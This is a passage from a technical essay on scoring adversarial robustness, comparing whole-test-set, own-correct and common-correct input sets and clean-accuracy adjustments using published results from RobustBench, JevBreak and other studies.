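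Some defences also abstain when they detect a suspicious input, and one that abstained on every input would never give a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to measure how abstention affects accuracy on clean data. They suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here would show how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for rejecting inputs becomes stricter. They add that refusing an adversarial image may be acceptable where refusing a noisy one is not. A score over the whole test set therefore needs a stated rule for abstentions. Counting every abstention as a failure would penalise a defence too heavily for correctly rejecting attacked images, but rejecting a clean image leaves the user without an answer.

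### What robust training costs in clean accuracy

Natural error would matter less if it were a small remainder in robust models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, shows that it is not. He took all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinarily trained models. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and versions of one method, MeanSparse, lead all four rankings. Subtracting their published accuracies gives the two kinds of error:

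| Ranking | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value within 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 6.40% | 18.32% |
| CIFAR-10, total change within 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.49% | 8.23% |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value within 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 24.87% | 30.35% |
| ImageNet, each pixel value within 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.20% | 16.68% |

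("Total change" is the Euclidean distance between the two images.)

On ImageNet, 56% of the leading model's failures under AutoAttack are images it misclassifies even without an attack. An attack success rate computed only on the images it classifies correctly would leave these failures out. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share is only 26%, so the choice between scoring the whole test set and scoring only correctly classified images matters less there.

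Some of this natural error is a price of the defence. On ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 robust models with an ordinary model of the same architecture, and the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. Across the four rankings, the average gap to a matched model ran from 3.5 to 17.5 points. For about half of the models he had to use a related architecture as a stand-in, and with exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The gap to the best ordinary model of any design was larger, at 7.7 to 29.5 points on average, but that comparison also reflects better architectures and, in some cases, more training data. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Some of its chart captions conflict with them: one puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give an average of 87.5%.)

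A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points gives users more wrong answers even when nobody is attacking. Robust accuracy counts these errors because it is measured on the whole test set. A rate measured only on correctly classified images leaves them out, and may even improve if the newly misclassified images were easy to attack.

### Often wrong or easily attacked

The reply to all this is that a single total can't tell a model that is often wrong from one that is easily attacked. Two CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's results have almost the same robust accuracy:

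| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues' model | 78.91% | 34.95% | 21.09% | 43.96% |
| Kim and Wang's model | 91.51% | 34.22% | 8.49% | 57.29% |

The model by Jang and colleagues makes more than twice as many mistakes on clean images as Kim and Wang's, while the attack breaks more of the images that Kim and Wang's model gets right. A researcher would probably start in different places to improve the two models, but the totals don't show this. The distinction also matters for measuring progress towards human-level abilities, which Carlini and colleagues list as one purpose of this research. They call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning ordinary accuracy, but a total that includes clean errors depends partly on that accuracy.

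Even for a user, robust accuracy by itself describes an extreme case, in which an attacker alters every input. If the attacker reaches only a share p of inputs, picked without regard to their content, the expected error rate is

**natural error + p × boundary error.**

With these figures, Kim and Wang's model makes fewer mistakes overall unless p is above about 94.5%, although its robust accuracy is slightly lower. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack are not very serious.

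Reporting clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, as AutoAttack and RobustBench do, answers most of the objection. A reader can use the two columns to calculate natural error, boundary error, the attack success rate on the own-correct set and the expected error for any p. Bunzel also keeps the clean-accuracy gap and robust accuracy separate, because combining them into one score would hide information. The two columns still don't give the common-correct rates, which require each model's result on each image.

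## The case for using each model's own correct inputs or adjusting for clean accuracy

Many researchers now report each model's attack success rate on the clean inputs that model classifies correctly, to measure the attack's effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do so to separate that effect from errors the model makes without the attack.

Own-correct scoring also keeps more data than the common-correct rule. *JevBreak* (2026) tests attacks on seven systems with the same 240 records. Without an attack, six of them answer at least 216 records correctly, but the seventh, GLiNER2.5, answers only 156 correctly. A common-correct set would therefore contain at most 156 records, and could contain as few as 12 if no two systems missed the same record. With own-correct sets, GLiNER2.5's errors don't remove any records from the other six systems' sets.

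The saving matters even more in large studies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 64 networks on each of three datasets, one for every combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods and four image sizes. The smallest dataset, photographs of vegetable seeds, has only about 450 test images.

A model's own-correct rate also stays the same when another model is added to the comparison. The rate depends on the model, the attack and the test inputs, so a later study that repeats the set-up can add an eighth system to the *JevBreak* results without recalculating the first seven.

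### The same rule, but different inputs

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether rates measured on each model's own correct inputs are comparable between models. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* uses these rates "to ensure comparability" between defences that differ in clean accuracy. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, warn that the correctly classified images may differ between models even when every model starts from the same test images.

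The first paper compares its own defence, PARDEF, with three earlier ones and an unprotected model. For one network, ResNet32, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, its clean accuracies imply these own-correct sets:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Images in the own-correct set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.88% | 9,288 |
| PARDEF | 91.24% | 9,124 |
| RA-BNN | 85.21% | 8,521 |
| BIN | 82.71% | 8,271 |
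| Aegis | 75.68% | 7,568 |

Scoring each defence on its own set stops Aegis's 2,432 clean errors from counting as successes for the attacker. But Aegis also faces a different test from PARDEF. Overall, Aegis had the lowest attack success rate against ProFlip, an attack that flips selected bits in the stored parameters. On this network it also had the smallest own-correct set, so part of its lead may come from images it had already misclassified. (Its low clean accuracy is itself in some doubt. Aegis lost 17.20 points of accuracy in this reproduction, against 1.26 in its original paper.)

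The effect could be large. A version of ProFlip adapted to PARDEF broke 40.12% of PARDEF's set, or about 3,660 images. If PARDEF correctly classified every image that Aegis did, plus another 1,556, the published rate is consistent with a success rate on the shared images anywhere from 27.8%, if the attack broke all of the extra images, to 48.4%, if it broke none of them.

Shirian and colleagues study attacks that limit the sum of all changes to an image's pixel values, and measure how much of the attacks' success remains when the change to any single value is also capped. Before the attack, ResNet-50 correctly classifies 766 of their 1,000 ImageNet images, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, correctly classifies 800. Between 566 and 766 images are therefore correct for both models. On CIFAR-10, their two ordinarily trained models get 9,497 and 9,478 of 10,000 images right, so they share at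 least 8,975 correct images. Excluding images that either model gets wrong therefore matters much less there.

Both papers are right, because they define a fair comparison differently. The own-correct rule applies the same definition of success to every model and ensures that no clean error counts as a successful attack, but it can test the models on different inputs.

The warning hardly weakens the main results of Shirian and colleagues, since they mostly compare attacks on one model. Capping each change at 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 89.03% to 84.99% on the same 766 images. When they compare how visible the capped and uncapped changes are, they narrow the set further to images on which both versions of the attack succeeded.

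Comparing the two models would be riskier, and not only because of the images. The attack also searched poorly on the transformer. Without a cap, the same attack succeeded on 63.50% of the transformer's set, but with a cap of 32/255 it succeeded on 78.75%, even though the uncapped attack could have made all the same changes. The poor search therefore accounts for at least 15 points of the transformer's apparent robustness, which looks much greater than ResNet-50's under the uncapped attack.

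### Dividing by clean accuracy

Researchers can keep the whole test set and adjust the result for clean accuracy instead of choosing a subset of inputs. Every adjustment requires assuming how two equally robust models should differ under perturbation when one is more accurate on clean inputs.

| Adjustment | Designed for | Two models count as equally robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy | General use | they keep the same fraction of their clean accuracy |
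| Share of above-chance performance retained | Text with words removed or shuffled | they keep the same fraction of their lead over guessing |
| Relative corruption error | Image corruptions such as blur and noise | their error rises by the same number of points |
| Effective robustness | Natural differences between test sets | they lie equally far above or below the trend for ordinary models |

The simplest adjustment is p/a, where a is clean accuracy and p is accuracy under perturbation. If p excludes inputs that the model misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly when perturbed, p/a is the share of the model's own correct inputs that it still classifies correctly under perturbation. The attack success rate on those inputs is then 1 − p/a, so the two measures always rank models the same way.

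*Geometry Is Not Robustness* has figures for two adversarially trained versions of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. At a budget of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 89.1% |

Dividing by clean accuracy widens the second version's lead from 2.3 points to 4.3, because that version started with fewer correct answers and kept more of them under attack. At a budget of 0.2 the adjustment hardly matters, because robust accuracy is 8.35% for the first version and 68.24% for the second. No plausible correction for a 1.6-point difference in clean accuracy could close that gap.

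### Retaining performance above chance

On a question with three possible answers, a model that understands nothing can still be right a third of the time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, therefore count only what a model achieves beyond guessing. They tested eight large language models, along with smaller models trained for the task, on natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed all the nouns, for example, or shuffled the words, and calculated

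**R = 100 × (p − c) / (a − c),**

where c is the accuracy of guessing, or 1/k for k possible answers.

The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a system can answer a share q of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is q + (1 − q)c, which exceeds c by q(1 − c). The factor 1 − c cancels in R, so R is the share of questions the system can answer without guessing after the perturbation, divided by the share before it.

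The correction can be large. RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, scored 87.8% on the MNLI dataset and had an R of 72 without nouns, which implies an accuracy of about 72.6%. A larger RoBERTa scored 56.1% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool strong models. Its R of 24 implies an accuracy of about 38.8% without nouns, only five or six points better than guessing. The plain ratios are 83% for MNLI and 69% for ANLI, which makes it look as if the larger model keeps most of its ability on ANLI. R also gives no credit to random or constant classifiers, because they start at chance and the formula becomes 0/0.

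R can still mislead if the perturbation changes how a model guesses. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions, up from 52%. Its R was 22 based on raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also subtracted each answer's average score over all the questions before picking the highest-scoring one, which removes a constant preference for one answer and raised R to 49.

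The guessing model doesn't suit worst-case attacks. After nouns are removed, a guess is right about as often as before, but an attacker can keep changing a correctly guessed input until the answer is wrong. Accuracy can then fall to zero, which would make RoBERTa's R on MNLI −61. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, guessing is right only 0.1% of the time, so R is nearly the same as the plain ratio.

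### Subtracting the clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, among them noise, blur and fog, at five severities each. They score every model against AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Let E(s) be a model's error at severity s of one corruption type, and E(clean) its clean error. Then

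**corruption error = Σ E(s) for the model / Σ E(s) for AlexNet**

**relative corruption error = Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] for the model / Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] for AlexNet.**

Each sum runs over the five severities, and the final scores average over the 15 types. The 2019 formula lacks the inner brackets, so a reader could think it subtracts the clean error only once. *DFM-X* (2023), a paper on data augmentation, includes the brackets.

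After subtracting clean error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets, and their plot suggests a decline. Without the subtraction, ResNet-50 appears to be a solid improvement, with a mean corruption error 76.7% of AlexNet's.

Gaussian noise shows how this happens. ResNet-50 makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet on noisy images. On clean images, ResNet-50's error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that AlexNet's error on noisy images averages 80%, so that ResNet-50's averages 64%. ResNet-50's error has then risen by 40.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5. The ratio of these increases is the relative corruption error, which is 110%. It stays above 100% as long as AlexNet's average error on noisy images is below about 98%.

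Dividing each model's reduced accuracy by its clean accuracy reverses the ranking that subtraction gives. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 36%, which is 47% of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet's falls from 56.5% to 20%, which is 35%. Both calculations are correct, but subtraction doesn't adjust for ResNet-50's higher starting accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the measure for average performance on corruptions that no adversary chose. It is misleading under a strong attack. If an attack reduces the accuracy of two undefended models from 92% and 80% to zero, the first loses 92 points and the second loses 80. Subtraction therefore makes the more accurate model look less robust, although neither model has any robustness.

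### Distance from the trend

Rather than assume a relation between clean and perturbed accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimate it from data. They took 78 ImageNet models with no special robustness training and fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on a different test set from its accuracy on the standard one. They fit it on the logit scale, log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. If β(a) is the prediction for a model with clean accuracy a, then

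**effective robustness = p − β(a).**

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new test set and another's falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first more robust, although the second is slightly more accurate on the new set. To use invented predictions, suppose the line predicts 67% for a model that starts at 80% and 82% for one that starts at 90%. The first model's effective robustness is then +8 points and the second's is −6.

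The method is only as reliable as the linear fit. For ImageNetV2, a new test set built to reproduce the original, the fit is nearly perfect, with an r² of 1.00. The linear fit can break down when the test images are selected using one model's mistakes. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and its trend bends sharply. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while accuracy rises steeply among models above it.

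A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy everywhere. On a video test that scores each model on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful method should beat both the trend and the model it started from.

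This adjustment has little effect under strong attacks. If an attack reduces every ordinary model's accuracy to zero, as happened to the one in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, β is zero at every clean accuracy and effective robustness equals robust accuracy. An evaluator could fit the line to adversarially trained models instead, but the score would then measure how far a model is above or below the typical defence. Taori and colleagues caution that the baseline may follow other trends on other shifts, and may depend on more than clean accuracy.

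### Harder inputs for the more accurate model

The main objection to own-correct scoring remains that a more accurate model usually takes a harder test. That can create a gap even between two models that respond identically to the attack. Suppose the attack breaks 20% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones, for both models:

| | Easy inputs right | Hard inputs right | Broken by the attack | Attack success rate |
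|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 600 | 300 | 120 + 210 | 36.7% |
| Model N | 600 | 100 | 120 + 70 | 27.1% |

N looks almost 10 points more robust because it misclassified 200 more of the hard inputs before the attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy doesn't correct this, since it gives the same retention rates.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show how much the inputs can matter. When the nouns were removed, every system that answered without first reasoning at length kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. R already adjusts for clean accuracy and guessing, but the difference between the datasets was still larger than most differences between the systems.

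One reply is to match the inputs on difficulty. An evaluator can calculate the attack success rate separately for easy and hard inputs, then average the two with the same weights for every model. With weights of two to one, M and N both score 36.7%. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models being compared. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that classify rows of a table, defines hard rows as the 10% closest to a row of the opposite class. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call a question easy if a separate classifier gets it right after reading only the second of its two sentences. For photographs, distance in pixel values would be a poor guide to difficulty, so an outside classifier is probably better. Two models can still be right on different inputs within the same group, so matching only reduces the problem.

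*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also makes a partial correction that takes less work. It perturbs the same own-correct rows with random noise of the same size as the attack's budget, then subtracts the share of predictions that the noise changes from the share that the attack changes. If the attack changes 36% of predictions and noise changes 9%, the difference is 27 points. Rows that flip under almost any small change count in both rates and cancel out. The difference still includes rows that only a deliberate attack can flip, and a more accurate model may have more of them.

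Matching models on clean accuracy is a weaker control than testing them only on inputs they all classify correctly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a wide-margin classifier with 92.2% accuracy and a narrow-margin classifier with 86.8%. The paper treats these accuracies as similar because accuracy varied by at least as much as this gap between training runs of the wide-margin model. The similarity makes it less likely that accuracy explains a difference in robustness, but it guarantees only that both models are right on at least 79% of the inputs.

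The other reply is to report results on more than one set. *JevBreak* reports the denominator of every own-correct rate and also gives accuracy under attack over all 240 records, so a reader can see that GLiNER2.5 started from 65% accuracy. An evaluator who has attacked each model's own-correct set in full and saved the outcome for each input can add the common-correct rate just by recounting, because those sets already contain every common-correct input.

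## Does the choice of inputs change which model looks more robust?

Few researchers have published results for the same models on more than one set of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues and Zimmerli and colleagues report accuracy alongside the attack success rate on each model's own-correct set, but neither score depends on which inputs two models share. Even fewer comparisons include a common-correct set. Su and colleagues made one in 2018 with 18 image classifiers, and *JevBreak* gives the counts for another, with two versions of one decision model (a system that picks an answer from a fixed list). In both cases, changing the set of inputs left the overall result the same, though the 2018 evidence is weaker than it looks.

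### Eighteen ImageNet models, tested twice

Su and colleagues asked whether the gains in ImageNet accuracy between 2012 and 2017 had made models less robust. Their models' clean accuracy ranged from 41.5%, for a very small MobileNet, to 82.7%, for NASNet. AlexNet, the oldest, had 56.9%.

The study used own-correct scoring. It tested each model on the same 1,000 randomly drawn validation images, excluding any that model misclassified. Going by the published accuracies, this would have left about 827 images for NASNet and about 415 for the small MobileNet.

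The main attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the model returned the specific wrong label that Su and colleagues had picked at random. The strongest attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every model, so success rates didn't show which models were more robust. The researchers instead searched for the smallest change that worked on each image and averaged the sizes of those changes. They measured each change both as the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) and as the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), which they divided by the number of pixels because the models take images of different sizes.

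They then fitted a line to the results:

**distance = a + b × ln(clean error).**

A positive b means that models with fewer clean errors are easier to attack. For ℓ∞, b was 0.029, so halving a model's clean error would reduce the distance by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.020. That is a large reduction compared with the distance of 0.038 that the line predicts for AlexNet. Su and colleagues concluded that designers who pursue accuracy alone may end up with less robust models.

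Scoring each model on the images it classifies correctly gives a more accurate model a harder test, which could also explain the trend. About 500 of NASNet's images had been misclassified by at least one other model, and these may have lowered its average.

Some evidence suggests that images that are hard to classify are also easy to attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compared which of 500 images survived AutoAttack on 16 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between models was 0.82. A baseline built from the images' difficulty without an attack reached 0.79, so the paper attributes much of the agreement to general difficulty.

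Su and colleagues checked their result by repeating it on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and reported consistent trends and conclusions. The fitted lines give a more mixed picture. The last two columns below come from putting the two models' clean errors into each formula:

| Distance | Images | Slope b | Intercept a | AlexNet | NASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, in units of 0.01 | own-correct | 2.9 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
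| ℓ∞, in units of 0.01 | 327 shared | 4.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2, in units of 0.00001 | own-correct | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2, in units of 0.00001 | 327 shared | 0.90 | 1.73 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

For both distances, the trend keeps its direction on the images that every model classifies correctly, but the ℓ∞ slope is 48% steeper and the ℓ2 slope is about 18% shallower. If harder images explained part of the original trend, both slopes should have become shallower, but only the ℓ2 slope did.

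Moving to the shared images raises AlexNet's ℓ∞ distance by 30% but lowers its ℓ2 distance by 17%. The two distances come from different attacks, so they needn't change in the same direction, but a disagreement this large is strange for one model on the same images.

A copying error may be the cause. The ℓ∞ equation for the 327 images is identical to the one under the plot of a different experiment, which targeted the model's least likely label. That target is harder to reach, so distances should be larger, and AlexNet's distance on the ℓ2 line is indeed 22% higher there than in the main experiment. The repeated equation therefore fits the least-likely experiment better. If it belongs there, the ℓ∞ line for the 327 images was never published, and only the ℓ2 result can serve as a numerical check.

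Even the agreement in direction is weak evidence. Su and colleagues fitted the main lines to only six models, which they describe as the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beats them on both accuracy and robustness. Among frontier models, higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness, because otherwise one of them would beat another on both. If they chose the frontier again for the 327 images, the line had to slope the same way. If they kept the same six models, the repeat did test whether the trend held, but on six models rather than 18. It's also hard to tell from their scatter plots of the individual results whether two nearby models have swapped places.

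In one example from the same study, the choice of score mattered far more than the choice of images. One attack has a setting that makes it keep going until the wrong label leads by a fixed margin. At a margin of 40, the attack's success rate against one of the MobileNets was close to zero, although that model was among the most vulnerable when measured by distance. The models' raw outputs are on different scales, so a margin of 40 is much harder to reach on some models than on others.

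### Decision models on shared inputs

*JevBreak* offers a cleaner comparison. An attacker tries to force each wrong answer on each of 240 records separately, which gives 990 combinations of a record and a target. The paper calls these attack points. JEV 1.13 and its successor, JEV 1.14, had these results:

| Set | JEV 1.13 | JEV 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Own-correct attack points | 36.6% of 983 broken | 31.6% of 984 broken |
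| Common-correct attack points | 36.5% of 981 broken | 31.4% of 981 broken |
| Whole test set of 240 records | 35.0% survive | 39.6% survive |

The newer version is more robust by every rule. Switching between the rules in the first two rows could hardly have changed that result, since the common-correct rule removes only two attack points from one version's test and three from the other's. In the last row, a record survives only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack and the attacker can't force any of the wrong answers.

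The shared set makes the comparison more precise. The attack succeeded on both versions at 251 of the 981 attack points, only on JEV 1.13 at 107, only on JEV 1.14 at 57, and on neither at 566. If the two success rates are treated as coming from separate samples, their difference has a standard error (the typical error due to random sampling) of 2.1 points. Using the paired results reduces it to 1.3 points, so the 5.1-point difference goes from 2.4 standard errors to 3.9. Both standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because several attack points come from the same record.

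All seven systems answered correctly on 641 attack points. *JevBreak* doesn't list the attacker's success rate against each system on that set, but its other figures give bounds. The attacker broke about 311 of JEV 1.14's points in total, so it broke at most about 311 of these 641, or 48.5%. It failed on only about 112 of GPT-6-luna's points in total, so it broke at least about 529 of the 641, or 82.5%. The attacker broke 72 of the shared points on all seven systems, so its success rate against each system is at least 11.2%.

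| System | Success rate on own-correct points | Possible rate on the 641 shared points |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 31.6% | 11.2% to 48.5% |
| JEV 1.13 | 36.6% | 11.2% to 56.2% |
| strands-2B | 57.3% | 39.5% to 81.1% |
| clef | 69.1% | 53.7% to 100% |
| decider-4b | 78.9% | 70.0% to 100% |
| gpt-6-luna | 88.2% | 82.5% to 100% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 99.4% | 99.4% to 100% |

These limits determine the order for nine of the 21 pairs, and that order always matches the own-correct ranking. For example, JEV 1.14 is more robust than clef on the shared points whatever the individual results were. The limits overlap for the other 12 pairs, most of which have closer own-correct rates.

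Ranking the seven systems by the share of all 240 records that survive gives the same order, though Clef (21 records) and decider-4b (20) are nearly tied. Decider-4b initially answered fewer records correctly, so the two systems have the same survival rate, 9.2%, among the records each got right.

### A reversal in published scores

Adversarially trained image classifiers are a harder test, because many of them have similar robustness but quite different clean accuracy. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models categorize images as people do. As background, they list clean and robust accuracy for 17 models from RobustBench, measured on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

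XCiT-S12 and WRN-50-2 swap places in the robustness ranking depending on the rule for choosing inputs. XCiT-S12 is a small vision transformer. WRN-50-2 is a convolutional network, and the version used here is from Chen and colleagues (2024).

| | XCiT-S12 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 43.1% | 42.4% |
| Retention rate under AutoAttack | 57.9% | 60.9% |
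| Robust accuracy under PGD, 100 steps | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Retention rate under PGD, 100 steps | 61.7% | 69.5% |

Under AutoAttack, XCiT-S12 is more robust on the whole test set, but WRN-50-2 is more robust when each model is tested only on the images it classified correctly before the attack. XCiT-S12 classifies 49 more images correctly than WRN-50-2 before the attack and only seven more after it.

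Sampling error could easily account for the reversal. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 0.7-point gap in robust accuracy would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the 3.1-point gap in retention would have a standard error of 2.6 points. Neither gap reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Both models were tested on the same images, so the true standard errors are probably smaller. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* gives a figure of 0.82 for agreement. If the two models' results under attack had that correlation, the standard error for robust accuracy would fall to about 0.9 points, which is still larger than the gap of 0.7. A lead of seven images would be hard to attribute to chance only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 11 of the 1,000 attacked images, which is unlikely for two such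 different designs.

The retention gap is more likely to be real. If the models share 65% of the images, the gap would exceed two standard errors if their results on those images had a correlation of about 0.7 or more. That is a high correlation to expect, since the two JEV versions have a correlation of only 0.63 on their shared points. At most, the figures support a tie in robust accuracy and a possible lead for WRN-50-2 in retention.

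The reversal also depends on the attack. Under PGD alone, WRN-50-2 leads on both scores. Switching to AutoAttack lowers WRN-50-2's robust accuracy by 6.0 points and XCiT-S12's by only 2.9, which puts XCiT-S12 narrowly ahead on the whole test set.

Among the 17 models there are 136 possible pairs, and AutoAttack reverses six of them between the two rules:

| Higher robust accuracy | Higher retention rate | Gap in robust accuracy | Gap in retention |
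|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | WRN-50-2 | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Peng and colleagues' model | ViT-S-ConvStem | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| XCiT-L12 | ViT-S-ConvStem | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B (Rodriguez-Munoz) | ViT-S-ConvStem | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Swin-B (Rodriguez-Munoz) | ConvNeXt-T-ConvStem | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L (Rodriguez-Munoz) | ConvNeXt-S-ConvStem | 1.9 | 1.7 |

None of these 12 gaps reaches two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. With a correlation of 0.82, some would, but at least one of the two gaps in every row would still fall short. So the table contains no pair of models whose order clearly reverses when the rule changes.

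Reversals are rare here because robust accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and retention, and clean accuracy varies much less. The most accurate of the 17 models is 1.14 times as accurate as the least accurate, while the highest retention rate is 1.51 times the lowest. So if one model's retention rate is more than 1.14 times another's, its robust accuracy must also be higher. The more accurate models in this group also tend to have higher retention, which makes reversals less likely. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.97, and the same model comes first in both.

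The choice of inputs could more easily change which model looks more robust if the models' clean accuracies differed more, as in the invented example with 1,000 inputs, where A was 1.5 times as accurate as B on clean inputs.

### Why published accuracies don't give the common-correct result

The six reversals are between whole-test-set and own-correct scoring. For the common-correct rule, clean accuracies only limit how many images two models share.

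Suppose two models classify a and b of the same n images correctly, and both are right on k. Adding a and b counts the shared images twice, so the number that at least one model gets right is a + b − k. This can't exceed n, so k is at least a + b − n. It also can't be negative or larger than either model's own total. Therefore

**max(0, a + b − n) ≤ k ≤ min(a, b).**

The limits from Wei and colleagues on one model's answers before and after a perturbation follow from the same counting.

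XCiT-S12 correctly classifies 745 of the 1,000 images, and WRN-50-2 correctly classifies 696. The common-correct set therefore contains between 441 and 696 images. It has 441 if the models have no errors in common, and 696 if XCiT-S12 correctly classifies every image that WRN-50-2 does.

Neither end settles which model is more robust on the shared images:

| Shared images | Possible retention, XCiT-S12 | Possible retention, WRN-50-2 |
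|---|---|---|
| 441 | 28.8% to 97.7% | 38.3% to 96.1% |
| 696 | 54.9% to 61.9% | 60.9% |

With 696 shared images, WRN-50-2's own-correct set is the common-correct set, so its rate on the shared images is known exactly. XCiT-S12 still classifies 431 images correctly under attack, but its score on the shared images depends on how many of those 431 are among the 49 that WRN-50-2 misclassified. XCiT-S12 is ahead if the number is six or fewer, tied if it is seven, and behind if it is eight or more.

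As long as a + b is at least n, the upper and lower limits on the overlap differ by n − max(a, b), the number of clean errors the more accurate model makes, which is 255 images here. Clean accuracies therefore tell us much more about the overlap on easy test sets. In Bunzel's compilation, the leading CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.60%, so its overlap with any other model is known to within 6.4 percentage points. For the ImageNet leader, at 78.80%, the uncertainty can reach 21.2 points. The two JEV versions were so accurate that their totals alone placed the overlap between 977 and 983 attack points, and the actual overlap was 981.

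A large gap in robustness can also show which of two models is more robust even when we don't know which images both classify correctly, as it did for nine pairs of decision models. Ranking closer pairs requires each model's result on each image. An AutoAttack run already produces these results, and RobustBench distributes the 17 models, so other researchers could generate the missing lists.

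## How the set of compared models decides which inputs remain

The set of inputs that every model classifies correctly can't be larger than the set that the least accurate model classifies correctly. Adding a model to the comparison either shrinks the shared set or leaves it unchanged.

### Two images or 327

In the study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, at most about 415 of the 1,000 test images could remain, because the weakest model, a small MobileNet, classified only about that many correctly. The accuracies don't set a useful lower limit, since the 18 models made roughly 5,000 errors in total, more than enough for each image to have been misclassified by at least one model.

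If the 18 models had erred independently, the share of images that all of them classified correctly would be the product of their accuracies, which is 0.22%, or about two of the 1,000 images. Su and colleagues were left with 327, apparently out of the same 1,000. The weakest model, the MobileNet, misclassified about 585 images, so at most about 415 could remain. The other 17 models removed only about 88 more, leaving 79% of that maximum.

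Models tend to fail on the same images, so more inputs remain than if their errors were independent. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured this overlap on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Trivial or impossible*. They trained 13 variants of one small network, changing, for example, the architecture, the optimiser or the order of the training data. The variants' average accuracy was 69.05%. If their errors were independent, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of the images and wrong on less than one image. Instead, all 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and wrong on 14.3%. The pattern held for 11 models chosen to be radically different from one another, including a vision transformer, an adversarially trained network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Nearly every model was right on 46.0% of the images, and nearly every model was wrong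 on 11.5%.

Shared difficulty explains why so many images survive, and also why the survivors are unusual. Suppose each model has the same chance p of classifying a particular image correctly, and the models' answers are otherwise unrelated. The image survives a pool of n models with probability pⁿ:

| Chance that one model is right | Survives 1 model | Survives 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 39.7% |
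| 70% | 70% | 0.16% |

The easier image is 1.4 times as likely as the harder one to remain when the set contains one model, and about 240 times as likely when it contains 18. A large set therefore leaves almost only images that any reasonable model classifies correctly.

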